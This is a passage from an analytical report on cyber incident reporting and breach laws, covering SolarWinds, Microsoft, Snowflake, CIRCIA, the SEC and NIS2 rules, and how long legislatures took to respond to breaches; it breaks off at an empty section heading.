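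Manufacturers that do not look for such attacks may never learn of them, a weakness that California's first breach notification law also had. The Cyber Resilience Act addresses this separately by requiring manufacturers, from 11 December 2027, to test their products' security regularly, ship them with secure settings and fix flaws throughout a support period that will normally last at least five years.

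## Why did breaches of shared software suppliers lead to reporting to governments?

An intruder who breaches a supplier that runs or updates software for thousands of organisations can get into many of them at once, and each customer sees only its own part of the attack. Notification laws did little to solve this problem because they cover personal data, and the intruders often wanted emails, passwords or a way into a government network. After the SolarWinds breach of 2020 and the attack on the Colonial Pipeline in 2021, American officials and legislators decided that a government agency should see all the parts together. They began to require companies to report serious incidents to the government, usually in confidence and within a few days.

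### How one failure reached many customers

| Breach | What the attackers used | Customers reached | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Software updates | About 18,000 organisations received the altered update; the attackers went further into nine US agencies and about 100 companies | FireEye, a security company and itself a victim |
| Microsoft, 2023 | A stolen key for signing logins | 22 organisations and 503 people | The US State Department, a customer |
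| Snowflake, 2024 | Customers' stolen passwords | About 165 organisations received warnings | Mandiant, a security company |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Stolen access tokens | More than 700 organisations | Salesloft, the supplier |

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders whom the US government later identified as Russian foreign intelligence officers broke into the system that SolarWinds used to build Orion and added hidden code to updates released between March and June 2020. The updates carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, so customers who followed the usual advice to install updates promptly let the intruders in. The attack became public only in December, after staff at the security company FireEye noticed a second phone registered to an employee's login and traced the intrusion to Orion.

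No federal law required FireEye to tell the government what it had found. SolarWinds told investors on 14 December because it was a listed company. Federal agencies had to report breaches of their own systems. Microsoft could see intrusions at several agencies, but its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company's contracts stopped it from telling one agency about a breach at another, so it had to ask each victim to contact the others.

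A duty to report might not have exposed the attack sooner. In May 2020 the Justice Department noticed strange traffic from a server running Orion and told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US civilian networks, but neither understood what the traffic meant. The best argument for a general duty is that CISA might have understood it if other customers had sent similar reports, though nobody can test that now.

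In 2023, intruders used a stolen signing key to take email from Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's systems use such keys to sign the digital tokens that show a user has logged in. This key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it open business and government mailboxes too. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to study major incidents, reported in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the key gave access to essentially any mailbox on the service. The intruders chose their targets carefully, among them the Commerce Secretary and the American ambassador to China. The State Department alone lost about 60,000 emails.

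State Department analysts found the intrusion in mid-June through a custom alert they called "Big Yellow Taxi". Microsoft faced legal and contractual limits on giving victims' names to the government without the victims' consent, and the FBI received a list of the American accounts only on 10 July. The company also put off contacting CISA until it was surer of the facts. It wrote to the victims, but some mistook its messages for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email telling him to change his password looked fraudulent, and he learned of the breach from the FBI a month later.

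Snowflake rents out databases that companies use to store and analyse data. In 2024 criminals logged in to its customers' accounts with passwords that malicious software had stolen from the computers of employees and contractors, in some cases years earlier. The accounts did not require a second login step. Mandiant traced a stolen database to one customer's Snowflake account in April and warned Snowflake about a wider campaign in May. Mandiant found no sign that anyone had broken into Snowflake itself.

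Under the shared responsibility model, Snowflake's customers manage their own logins, so the duty to disclose the thefts fell on them. AT&T had call and text records stolen for nearly all its mobile customers, about 110 million people. Ticketmaster's owner, Live Nation, disclosed a theft on 31 May 2024. Snowflake had no comparable duty to the public, though it was best placed to know how many customers shared the weakness. That October it began requiring a second login step by default for people using new accounts.

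The 2025 thefts came through Drift, a chatbot that companies use on their websites to talk to possible buyers. Drift saved these conversations in its customers' sales databases, mostly at Salesforce, and held an access token for each database. A token lets one program use another without a password, so a thief who has one can get in without passing a second login step. An intruder got into the code repository of Drift's owner, Salesloft, between March and June, and later took the tokens from Drift's cloud systems. From 8 to 18 August the intruder used them to copy customers' data, then searched it for more passwords and keys. The internet company Cloudflare found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all. Okta, which sells login software, avoided the theft because its Salesforce account accepted connections only from a list of approved internet addresses.

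Salesloft is privately owned, so it had no public shareholders to inform. Most of the stolen data were business contact details and support messages, which few state notification laws cover. Any duty to disclose the breach therefore came mainly from its contracts with customers. The company announced a problem on 20 August and said at first that it affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. About a week later, Google's researchers warned that customers should treat every token Drift held as stolen.

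### The first orders to report

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, five months after the SolarWinds disclosure and five days after the attack on the Colonial Pipeline. Its text deals mainly with the problems that SolarWinds had exposed, even though the pipeline attack was more recent. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself impose duties on private companies, so Biden used the government's buying power. He told officials to remove contract terms that stopped technology suppliers from sharing information about incidents, the obstacle Smith had described. New terms would require suppliers to report incidents, the most serious within three days of detection. Agencies would also ask software sellers to show that they built their products securely.

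The officials who write federal contract rules did not propose the reporting clause until October 2023, and their version gave contractors eight hours to report an incident. Separate rules for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information were nearly final three years later. Those rules will require reports within 72 hours, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026).

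Colonial Pipeline was a shared supplier of fuel rather than software, and carried about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021, criminals who had entered through an old remote-access account locked some of its business computers and demanded a ransom. Colonial shut the pipeline down for five days and paid about $4.4 million. Drivers queued for petrol across the south-east. Colonial told the FBI about the attack, and the acting director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said at a Senate hearing that his agency had heard from the FBI and not from Colonial.

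The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security as well as airport screening, had until then relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines. On 27 May it issued a directive that required operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, name a security coordinator whom officials could reach at any time, and compare their defences with the guidelines. The directive closed the gap that the hearing had exposed. The TSA could act within three weeks because a 2001 law let it issue emergency directives without public consultation. Operators found the 12-hour deadline too tight, and the TSA extended it to 24 hours the following year.

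### CIRCIA and its unfinished rule

Requiring other industries to report breaches took an act of Congress. PubKGroup's *Senators Introduce Bipartisan Legislation* describes an early bill by 14 senators that covered federal contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. Its lead sponsor, Mark Warner, wanted reports within 24 hours and heavy fines. Industry preferred the longer deadline in a House bill, whose penalties Warner called "toothless", according to PubKGroup's *Cyber Incident Reporting Bills May Merge*. Senators Gary Peters and Rob Portman proposed a 72-hour deadline and added a requirement to report ransom payments. PubKGroup's *Senate Committee Releases Cyber Incident Reporting Bill* explains that a new office in CISA would analyse the reports and send out alerts.

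Congress left the reporting duty out of its 2021 defence bill after negotiators failed to agree. It passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the law to the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline breaches, and its urgency to fears of attacks connected to the war. The invasion probably explains the law's timing better than the breaches do, but the breaches had already led to the bills that supplied its main terms.

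CIRCIA requires operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. An incident can qualify if a breach at a cloud provider or elsewhere in the supply chain let an intruder into the operator's systems or stopped its operations, so an operator may have to report a breach that was a supplier's fault. Industry won the longer deadline and avoided Warner's fines. If a company doesn't report, CISA can ask for information, then issue a subpoena, and finally refer the matter to the Justice Department.

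None of these duties has taken effect, because Congress left CISA to write a rule defining which organisations and incidents the law covers. CISA's draft, published in April 2024, would have covered about 316,000 organisations, including many that sell technology to the federal government, and probably both SolarWinds and Microsoft. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that many commenters wanted a narrower scope and closer alignment with other federal reporting rules. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline, and a shutdown of its parent department caused further delay. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the rule was still awaiting approval on 10 November. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that this review gives companies one more chance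 to press for changes.

The complaint about overlapping rules has some basis. In a 2023 study, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal incident reporting requirements, run by 22 agencies. A utility can still have to file several reports on one incident, each with its own deadline and definitions, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has promised that the final CIRCIA rule will fit with existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)). Until the rule takes effect, most companies can choose whether to report incidents to CISA.

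### Investors and European authorities

In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, voted three to two to require listed companies to disclose serious incidents publicly. A company must file a notice describing the incident and its likely effects within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. It must make that decision "without unreasonable delay". The SEC refused to exempt incidents on a supplier's systems, so a listed company that loses data through a provider such as Snowflake may have to disclose the loss even if it knows little about how it happened.

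The attorney general can postpone disclosure if it would endanger national security or public safety. AT&T learned of the theft from its Snowflake account in April 2024 but did not disclose it until 12 July, because the Justice Department approved two delays. Although the disclosure rule was designed for investors, the delays also kept AT&T's customers from learning of the theft for almost three months.

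The SEC applied older rules against misleading investors to customers of SolarWinds. In October 2024, four technology companies agreed to pay nearly $7 million in total to settle charges that they had played down how the breach affected them. In May 2025, bank trade groups asked the SEC to withdraw the four-day rule, arguing partly that criminals could use it to pressure victims. A ransomware gang had tried something similar in November 2023, when it complained to the SEC that the software company MeridianLink had not disclosed the gang's attack.

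The European Union's second Network and Information Security Directive, NIS2, requires reports in three stages:

- An early warning is due within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. It says whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether other countries might feel the effects.
- A fuller notification, with a first assessment of severity, is due within 72 hours.
- A final report on the cause and the remedies is due within one month of that notification.

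Reports under NIS2 go to a national cybersecurity team or regulator. Reporting in stages gives officials a warning while the organisation is still working out what happened. Microsoft was reluctant to give CISA such a warning in 2023. NIS2 covers medium and large organisations in 18 sectors, including cloud providers, so a supplier can have its own duty to report and need not wait for its customers. It also requires organisations to manage the risks from their suppliers.

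The SolarWinds attack cannot have prompted the EU's NIS2 directive, because the European Commission proposed the directive on 16 December 2020, three days after the attack became public. The proposal was a planned revision of a 2016 law that already required some operators to report incidents. The EU adopted it in December 2022 and gave member states until October 2024 to write it into national law. Most missed that date, and in May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of them.

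### How reporting differs from notification

The American and European rules serve several audiences, and a company may have to satisfy all of them after one incident.

| | Notifying victims | Reporting to a government | Disclosing to investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | People can protect themselves | Officials can warn other targets, help the victim and spot a wider campaign | Investors can judge the cost |
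| Audience | Those whose data an intruder obtained | A cybersecurity agency or regulator | Anyone who reads the filing |
| Confidentiality | Little, since recipients can tell anyone | Usually strong | None |
| Trigger | Someone obtains certain kinds of personal data | A serious intrusion or disruption, even if no personal data leaves | The company decides the incident is material |
| Deadline | 30 days for businesses in California | 72 hours under CIRCIA | Four business days under the SEC rule |

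Older notification laws missed many incidents because they applied only when an intruder took certain types of data. A spy who reads a ministry's email or a criminal who stops a pipeline may take no data of those types. Legislators can also set a much shorter deadline for reporting to the government than for notifying the people affected, because a company knows very early that its systems have stopped but may need weeks to work out whose records an intruder copied. These early reports may contain mistakes, so the authorities have to accept corrections.

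Confidentiality is meant to encourage companies to report sooner and more frankly. CIRCIA exempts reports from public records requests and bars regulators from punishing a company on the basis of its report alone. Companies that report voluntarily can ask for similar protection from disclosure. But, as with reports under the GDPR, people outside government may never learn about an incident. Officials must also protect the information they receive about other organisations' weaknesses. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held security information about chemical plants.

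Reporting an incident to a government therefore cannot replace notifying the people it harmed. Several American states have since chosen government reporting for serious AI incidents, so it matters whether the people harmed will hear about them some other way.

### What the Cyber Safety Review Board found

Executive Order 14028 also created the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts loosely modelled on the agency that investigates American air crashes. Biden told it to start with SolarWinds, but it never published a review of that breach. Its first two reports covered a flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software library, and the hacking group Lapsus$. The third, on the 2023 Microsoft breach, was the first to examine a single company's conduct in detail.

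The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the breach was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Microsoft used to replace its consumer signing keys by hand, but it stopped in 2021 after the process caused a large outage. It had no automatic system to replace the keys and no alert for old ones, so a key due for retirement in March 2021 still worked two years later. The board interviewed other big cloud providers and found they had protections Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, kept a record of many of the login tokens it issued, so its systems could reject forged ones.

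Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft of the key and still does not know how it happened. In September 2023 it said publicly that the intruders had most probably found the key in a file saved after a system crash. It soon realised it had no evidence that the file contained the key, and told the board so in November. It corrected the public statement only on 12 March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft called the errors "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who thought the company had found the cause could not judge their own risk. No notification or reporting law would clearly have forced this correction, and the board obtained it without the power to compel evidence.

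The board made 25 recommendations. It said cloud providers should report suspected attacks by foreign states to the US government "even in the absence of a regulatory obligation", keep customers' access logs for at least six months at no extra charge, and help design phone alerts that victims would not mistake for spam. Providers approved under FedRAMP, the federal cloud programme, already had to report security incidents within an hour, so the board evidently thought this duty left too much out. It asked officials to consider putting the broader reporting duty into contracts, the approach Biden's order had also taken, but did not call for new legislation on reporting.

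Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then told staff to choose security over other priorities. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, credits the board with this change. Greene led the White House team that drafted the order and later worked on the Microsoft review, so he has an interest in the board's success. Microsoft had announced a security programme in November 2023 and disclosed a Russian break-in to its own executives' email two months later, and either event could have prompted the same instruction. The board's report probably made it harder for the company to treat the 2023 breach as an isolated failure.

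On 20 January 2025, the first day of Donald Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. These included the Cyber Safety Review Board, though TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal* notes that the memo did not name it. The board was in the early stages of reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) quotes a former member, Katie Moussouris, who expected any successors to have to start from scratch. Trump left the order that created the board in place, but had appointed no new members by September 2025.

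Salt Typhoon had also exposed a flaw in the board's design. The board sent its recommendations through CISA, and companies dealing with the intrusion worried that CISA would pass on what they told it in confidence. Greene spent weeks assuring them that it would not. He found them more comfortable sharing embarrassing details with the FBI and the intelligence agencies than with CISA, the one agency whose only job was defence. He now recommends moving the board away from CISA, starting reviews only after an incident is over, and giving the board a limited power to compel evidence.

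In November 2026, after a series of technology outages, members of both parties in Congress proposed a new board to review cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Congress could give such a board subpoena power, which Biden could not grant by executive order.

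## How long did it take for an incident to become a rule?

Twenty days after criminals locked Colonial Pipeline's computers, the TSA ordered pipeline operators to report cyber incidents. Britain passed its law on connected devices more than six years after the Mirai attack. Across 15 pairs of incident and rule, amendments to existing laws usually came sooner than new statutes, but the lag depended even more on whether someone had already written a suitable text.

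Each lag runs from public disclosure to the day the rule became final. A rule became final when it was signed in the United States, received royal assent in Britain or Australia, or was officially published (promulgated) in South Korea. A second lag runs to the day the rule's main duty took effect.

### The 127 days after Teale

California told its employees about the payroll breach on 21 May 2002. Governor Davis signed SB 1386 on 25 September, 127 days later, and the act took effect on 1 July 2003, 406 days after the disclosure. The signing came 141 days after staff found the intruder and 173 days after 5 April, the date usually given for the break-in.

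By 6 June, day 16, Senator Peace's bill included the duty to notify. Plural Policy records that the Assembly passed the bill on day 97 and the Senate agreed to the final text on day 101. The governor received it on day 111 and signed it 16 days later. Much of this pace was due to the legislative calendar. The two-year session ended on 31 August, and any unfinished bill would have died then. If the state had disclosed the breach in September, the bill would have had to wait for the next legislature.

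California laws usually take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Security Breach Notification Chart* (2014, since updated) lists five later rounds of amendments to the notification law, which took effect 82 to 123 days after signature. SB 1386 took 279 days because of the six-month delay added late in its passage. Without that delay, the second lag would have been about 225 days.

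### Two lost discs and a power to fine

On 20 November 2007 the British Chancellor, Alistair Darling, told Parliament that the tax authority had lost two discs with the details of 25 million people in the child benefit system. Out-Law (2007) reported that staff had sent the discs to the National Audit Office without recorded delivery. The authority's chairman resigned. The Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, had no power to fine an organisation for losing personal data in this way.

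Parliament was already considering a Criminal Justice and Immigration Bill with a data protection clause on a different problem. According to papers published by Discover Leveson, an archive of a later inquiry into the British press, the clause would have allowed prison sentences for people who obtained personal data unlawfully. On 23 April 2008 the House of Lords voted 134 to 130 against the government to add to the bill a new crime of intentionally or recklessly disclosing personal data.

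The new offence was so broad that it might have covered a company passing customers' details to a supplier, according to Out-Law's *Information Commissioner gets power to fine for privacy breaches*. Ministers did not want to keep it, but rejecting it outright would have looked complacent after the lost discs, so they replaced it with a power for the Commissioner to impose fines. The bill received royal assent on 8 May. The lag was 170 days, but the government settled on the fining power only in the last 15 days.

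Richard Thomas, the Commissioner at the time, says in ICO's *Loss of UK child benefit data* that the government's data losses "led directly" to the power to fine. He misdates the act that created the power to 2009 instead of 2008, but HRZone also links the Lords' amendment to the losses. Privacy lawyers had not expected fines. In November 2007, the pending bill included prison for data thieves but no fines for careless organisations, so a forecaster relying on it would have missed the fines.

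The power to fine took full effect on 6 April 2010, 868 days after Darling's statement. The *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008* first required ministers to set the maximum fine in regulations and the Commissioner to publish guidance that ministers had approved. The power did not apply to earlier breaches, so the Commissioner could not use it against the tax authority for the breach that Darling had announced.

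### Australia's higher penalties

Optus, an Australian phone company, disclosed on 22 September 2022 that an intruder had obtained data on nearly 10 million customers. The health insurer Medibank disclosed a breach three weeks later. On 26 October, Attorney-General Mark Dreyfus introduced a bill to raise the penalties for serious or repeated breaches of privacy law. In his speech on the bill (2022), he named Optus, Medibank and MyDeal, an online shop. The bill became law on 12 December, 81 days after the Optus disclosure, and took effect the next day.

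In *Bills Digest No. 30, 2022–23*, a briefing for members of parliament, Lai (2022) traces several provisions of the 2022 bill to a draft that the previous government had published in October 2021. The draft proposed penalties of up to A$10 million or 10 per cent of turnover for online platforms. The bill raised the maximum for any company from A$2.22 million to the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit gained or 30 per cent of turnover. The new figures matched those in a consumer law bill that both houses had passed by 27 October.

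The bill left harder problems unresolved. Lai pointed out that Optus had kept identity documents partly because another law required phone companies to retain such data, and higher penalties did not change that. The regulator had also sought a penalty in court only once since 2014. The next reforms, in the Parliament of Australia's *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024*, received assent on 10 December 2024. That was 810 days after the Optus disclosure, ten times as long as the higher penalties took.

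### South Korea's run of breaches

SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile network, reported a breach on 22 April 2025 that affected more than 23 million users. On 10 September, news coverage led the privacy regulator to investigate KT, another network, and the next day the regulator announced a plan for tougher fines. In late November the online retailer Coupang disclosed a breach, which the regulator later found had exposed about 37.5 million users.

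A parliamentary subcommittee approved higher fines on 15 December, about two weeks after Coupang's disclosure. The sponsors, from both main parties, cited recent breaches at "major companies", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Raised from the Previous 3%* (2025). The government promulgated the law on 10 March 2026, and it took effect on 11 September.

The law raises the maximum fine from 3 to 10 per cent of revenue. Chambers' *PIPA Amendment Passes National Assembly Plenary Session* (2026) explains that the higher limit applies to deliberate or grossly negligent violations that affect at least 10 million people or repeat an offence within three years. It also applies to breaches caused by a company ignoring an order to fix a problem. Financial News' *Severe Fine of 10% of Total Revenue for Leaks* (2026) adds that organisations must now warn people of a probable breach within 72 hours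 of becoming aware of the incident, even if they have not yet confirmed the breach. Large organisations do not have to obtain security certification until July 2027.

The higher limit does not apply to earlier breaches. The regulator fined Coupang a record US$409 million in June 2026 under the old law (South China Morning Post, *South Korea hits Coupang with record US$409 million fine for data breach*, 2026).

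The rule was promulgated 322 days after the SK Telecom breach but only about 100 days after Coupang's. Whether a draft already existed also depends on which breach is used, because the regulator had no public plan for these fines when SK Telecom reported its breach but had one by the time of Coupang's. The table counts from the SK Telecom breach, which came first in this series.

### Fifteen pairs

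The figures in brackets are days since disclosure. The table excludes product changes, orders against a single company, and rules that no particular incident clearly prompted. The last column shows whether the main duty had been written down before the incident, in a local draft or elsewhere.

| Incident and disclosure | Rule | Kind | Final | In force | Text already written? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
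| Teale, 21 May 2002 | California notification law | New statute | 25 Sep 2002 (127) | 1 Jul 2003 (406) | Yes, in another bill |
| ChoicePoint, 16 Feb 2005 | Georgia notification law | New statute | 5 May 2005 (78) | 5 May 2005 (78) | Elsewhere, in California's law |
| TJX, 17 Jan 2007 | Minnesota card data law | New statute | 21 May 2007 (124) | 1 Aug 2007 (196) | Elsewhere, in the card industry's standard |
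| TJX | Massachusetts notification law | New statute | Aug 2007 (about 200) | 31 Oct 2007 (287) | Elsewhere, in other states' laws |
| TJX | Massachusetts security rules | Agency rule | Sep 2008 (about 610) | 1 Mar 2010 (1,139) | No |
| Child benefit discs, 20 Nov 2007 | British power to fine | Amendment | 8 May 2008 (170) | 6 Apr 2010 (868) | No |
| Mirai, 21 Oct 2016 | California device law | New statute | 28 Sep 2018 (707) | 1 Jan 2020 (1,167) | No |
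| Mirai | US law on devices that agencies buy | New statute | 4 Dec 2020 (1,505) | 4 Dec 2022 (2,235) | No |
| Mirai | British device law | New statute | 6 Dec 2022 (2,237) | 29 Apr 2024 (2,747) | No |
| SolarWinds, 13 Dec 2020 | Executive Order 14028 | Executive order | 12 May 2021 (150) | 12 May 2021 (150) | No |
| SolarWinds | CIRCIA | New statute | 15 Mar 2022 (457) | Pending | Only a recommendation |
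| SolarWinds | CISA's reporting rule under CIRCIA | Agency rule | Pending | Pending | No |
| Colonial Pipeline, 7 May 2021 | TSA reporting order | Emergency directive | 27 May 2021 (20) | 28 May 2021 (21) | No |
| Optus, 22 Sep 2022 | Australian privacy penalties | Amendment | 12 Dec 2022 (81) | 13 Dec 2022 (82) | Partly, in a 2021 draft |
| SK Telecom, 22 Apr 2025 | South Korean fines | Amendment | 10 Mar 2026 (322) | 11 Sep 2026 (507) | No |

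Grouped by kind of rule, the lags in days are:

| Kind | Rules | Median until final | Range until final | Median until in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency directive | 1 | 20 | – | 21 |
| Executive order | 1 | 150 | – | 150 |
| Amendment | 3 | 170 | 81 to 322 | 507 |
| New statute | 8 | About 330 | 78 to 2,237 | About 790 |
| Agency rule that fills in a statute | 2 | – | About 610; the other still pending after 2,158 | – |

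The TSA could act quickly because it already had emergency powers and needed no vote. Amendments can also be quick because they can change a number in a law that companies already know, as Australia's did. Agency rules are slower, partly because a statute has to come first, but CISA's rule has also taken more than four and a half years since its statute, CIRCIA, passed.

Four of the eight new statutes came within about 200 days and the other four took more than 450, so hardly any took close to the median time.

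### Does a draft make a rule faster?

Only California in 2002 and Australia in 2022 clearly had a local draft of the main provision before the incident. Their lags were 127 and 81 days, compared with a median of 322 days for the other nine statutes and amendments. This is some evidence that a pre-existing bill shortens the lag, but it comes from only two cases, and Georgia, which had no local bill, was faster than both.

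Georgia, Minnesota and Massachusetts had texts from elsewhere to copy. Grouping their statutes with California's and Australia's, which also had a text to work from, gives lags of 78 to about 200 days, with a median of 124. The six rules without such a text took 170 to 2,237 days, with a median of 582. This wider grouping fits better, but it was chosen after looking at the data and would need new cases to confirm it.

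The choice of starting incident also helps explain the pattern. When several breaches happen in a row, counting from a later one shortens the lag and makes it more likely that a draft already exists. South Korea's law moves from the group without a draft to the group with one if the count starts with Coupang. CIRCIA took 457 days from SolarWinds, when there was no bill, but 19 days from Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when the bill was nearly finished. Counting from the incident closest to the signature will therefore make drafts appear to speed up laws, even if they don't.

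Most of the fast statutes dealt with notification, which is cheap for companies, while the slow ones about devices required manufacturers to change their products. The cost of the rules may therefore explain some of the difference in speed that the table attributes to ready texts.

### How much the choice of pairs matters

The 15 rules come from only nine incidents, and Mirai accounts for the three longest completed lags. Without Mirai, the median for new statutes falls from about 330 days to 127. Adding one case to the full set would lower it to 214. In May 2006 the US Department of Veterans Affairs disclosed the theft of computer equipment holding data on 26.5 million people, and President George W. Bush signed a law on breaches at the department that December, 214 days later. Regan (2009) counts it among the few narrow notification laws that Congress had passed.

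Every row also ends in a rule or a pending one, so the table cannot show how likely a rule is after an incident. It cannot include slow responses to recent breaches either. Governments have had ten years to respond to Mirai but less than two to respond to the SK Telecom breach.

Nobody seems to have published a study that measures the time from incident to rule across different kinds of incident. Researchers have mostly used the dates of state notification laws to test whether the laws worked. The closest result comes from Romanosky and colleagues, who found that the amount of identity theft in a state did not predict when it passed its law. The security-focused Shostack + Friends Blog (2008) plotted the dates of 42 laws passed after the ChoicePoint breach but did not compare them with responses to other breaches.

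The spread of those laws is still a useful check on the table, because the incident and the available text were the same for every state. Roll Call's *What's a data breach?* (2015) reports that 22 states passed notification laws in 2005, and that 36 had one by October 2006, counting California. The median state of the 49 that followed California therefore acted between ten and twenty months after ChoicePoint's disclosure, compared with 78 days for Georgia. The last two states took 13 years.

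## How often did incidents lead to no law, and laws come without an incident?

Breaches are so common that anyone who looks back from a law for its cause will usually find a recent one. *Congress Still AWOL on Data Breach Disclosures* (Mark, 2008) cites a count of 516 in the United States in the first nine months of 2008. The 15 pairs of incident and rule measured above came from this kind of search.

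Suppose ten new data security laws were passed, nine of them after a large breach, and there were 900 large breaches in the same period. At most one breach in 100 would have led to a law. Researchers who studied only the laws could overestimate how often breaches lead to them, an error called selection bias. To avoid it, they would also need to count the breaches that led to no law, and compare how often laws appeared with and without a breach.

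| | New law | Little or no new law |
|---|---|---|
| **Large incident** | Teale and California's notification law; Optus and Australia's higher penalties | Equifax in Congress; Salt Typhoon; Capital One |
| **No particular incident** | The EU's GDPR and AI Act; Virginia's 2021 privacy act | Washington state's privacy bill, which failed in 2019, 2020 and 2021 |

The right-hand column, where no law passed, is harder to fill because few people write histories of failed bills. The bottom right cell, with neither an incident nor a law, is by far the largest because it covers most subjects in most years. An incident can also belong in more than one cell, depending on which jurisdictions' laws are counted.

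### What followed Equifax

On 7 September 2017 Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, disclosed that intruders had taken Social Security numbers and other personal details. The final count of people affected was about 148 million. GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that the intruders got in through a website where consumers disputed errors in their credit records. Equifax had not fixed a known software flaw, despite a government warning.

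After the Equifax breach, Congress held hearings, and the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee said federal security standards were long overdue. A year later the bills had "petered out", according to Axios' *After Equifax's mega-breach, nothing changed* (2018). Michelle Richardson of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, blamed the distractions of a new administration. She said that by then, congressional staff who called her group mentioned the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data before Equifax.

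Congress did change one thing, so the headline overstates the case. In May 2018, 259 days after Equifax disclosed its breach, President Trump signed a law that mainly loosened rules for banks. It also made credit freezes free nationwide, where bureaus in many states had charged for them. EPIC, a privacy group that had asked Congress for free freezes, notes that the law also gave active service members free credit monitoring. But a free freeze doesn't make a credit bureau protect the data it holds.

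New York went further. In June 2018 its financial regulator required credit bureaus to register with the state and follow its cybersecurity rules, and in July 2019 the state passed a broader data security law. That month Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal agencies and the states, but the settlement bound only Equifax. The breach led to a new federal clause, new state rules and a large payment, but not the general federal law that most observers had expected.

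### Why Congress never passed a general breach law

Senator Dianne Feinstein of California introduced a federal notification bill in 2003, but few colleagues took an interest. After the ChoicePoint breach in 2005, she attached it to a larger privacy bill by Senator Patrick Leahy. InternetNews' *Feinstein Charges Again on Data Breach Notification Bill* reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the measure but the full Senate never voted on it. By 2011 she had introduced a notification bill in five Congresses in a row, according to Inside Privacy's *Feinstein Introduces Breach Notice Bill*. The House passed a similar bill by Representative Bobby Rush in 2009, but it did not become law either.

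Part of the problem was that too many committees had a claim to the subject. The Congressional Research Service (2006) counted eight with jurisdiction over some part of it. Mark (2007), in *When Is a Breach a Breach?*, describes a dispute over jurisdiction between the Judiciary and Commerce committees in the Senate and another in the House, and argues that nothing passed because politicians could not agree on who would get the credit. Mark was a columnist critical of Congress, and his explanation fits the early years better than the later ones, since a bill passed both its committee and the House in 2009.

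The dispute over state law lasted longer. Companies wanted a single national rule to replace dozens of state ones, but that could weaken existing protections. In 2005, Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the three bills before Congress each treated state law differently. Two years later, Feinstein and Leahy both proposed to override every state law, including stricter ones, and to let companies skip notice if they judged there was no "significant" risk of harm. Route Fifty's *Don't undo progress, California legislator asks* reports that Joseph Simitian, who co-wrote California's law, supported a federal law but warned against a weak one.

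Each new state law made this harder to settle, because a federal bill had more existing rights to preserve. Each one also made it matter less if Congress passed nothing. Once more than 40 states required notice, a national company had to tell most of its customers about a breach anyway.

A third dispute concerned who could enforce the law. Consumer groups wanted individuals to be able to sue, while business groups feared a flood of class actions. Legislators also disagreed about agencies' powers. Representative Marsha Blackburn's narrow 2015 bill did not let the FTC widen the definition of personal information, a power Rush's version had included. Rush offered his bill as an amendment and lost largely on party lines, according to Roll Call's *No Federal Standards on Consumer Data Protection* (2015). The Congressional Research Service's *Data Security and Breach Notification Legislation* (2015)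 adds that the pending proposals could have given the FTC more authority at the expense of the FCC, the telecoms regulator.

The same arguments stopped a broader privacy bill in 2022. A House committee approved it 53 to 2, but the full House never voted on it. The bill would have overridden most state privacy laws and allowed some private lawsuits. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, objected that it protected people less than California's own law, and business lobbyists disliked the lawsuits.

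Congress did pass narrow breach notification laws, for the veterans' department in 2006 and for health records in 2009. Regan (2009) notes in *Federal Security Breach Notifications* that the health requirement was part of that year's economic stimulus act. Neither law had to replace a general state law covering every kind of business, so the hardest dispute, over whether to override state laws, hardly arose. A forecaster could have made better predictions by asking which federal rules would leave state laws in place than by asking how bad the latest breach was.

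### A ruling that lasted ten months

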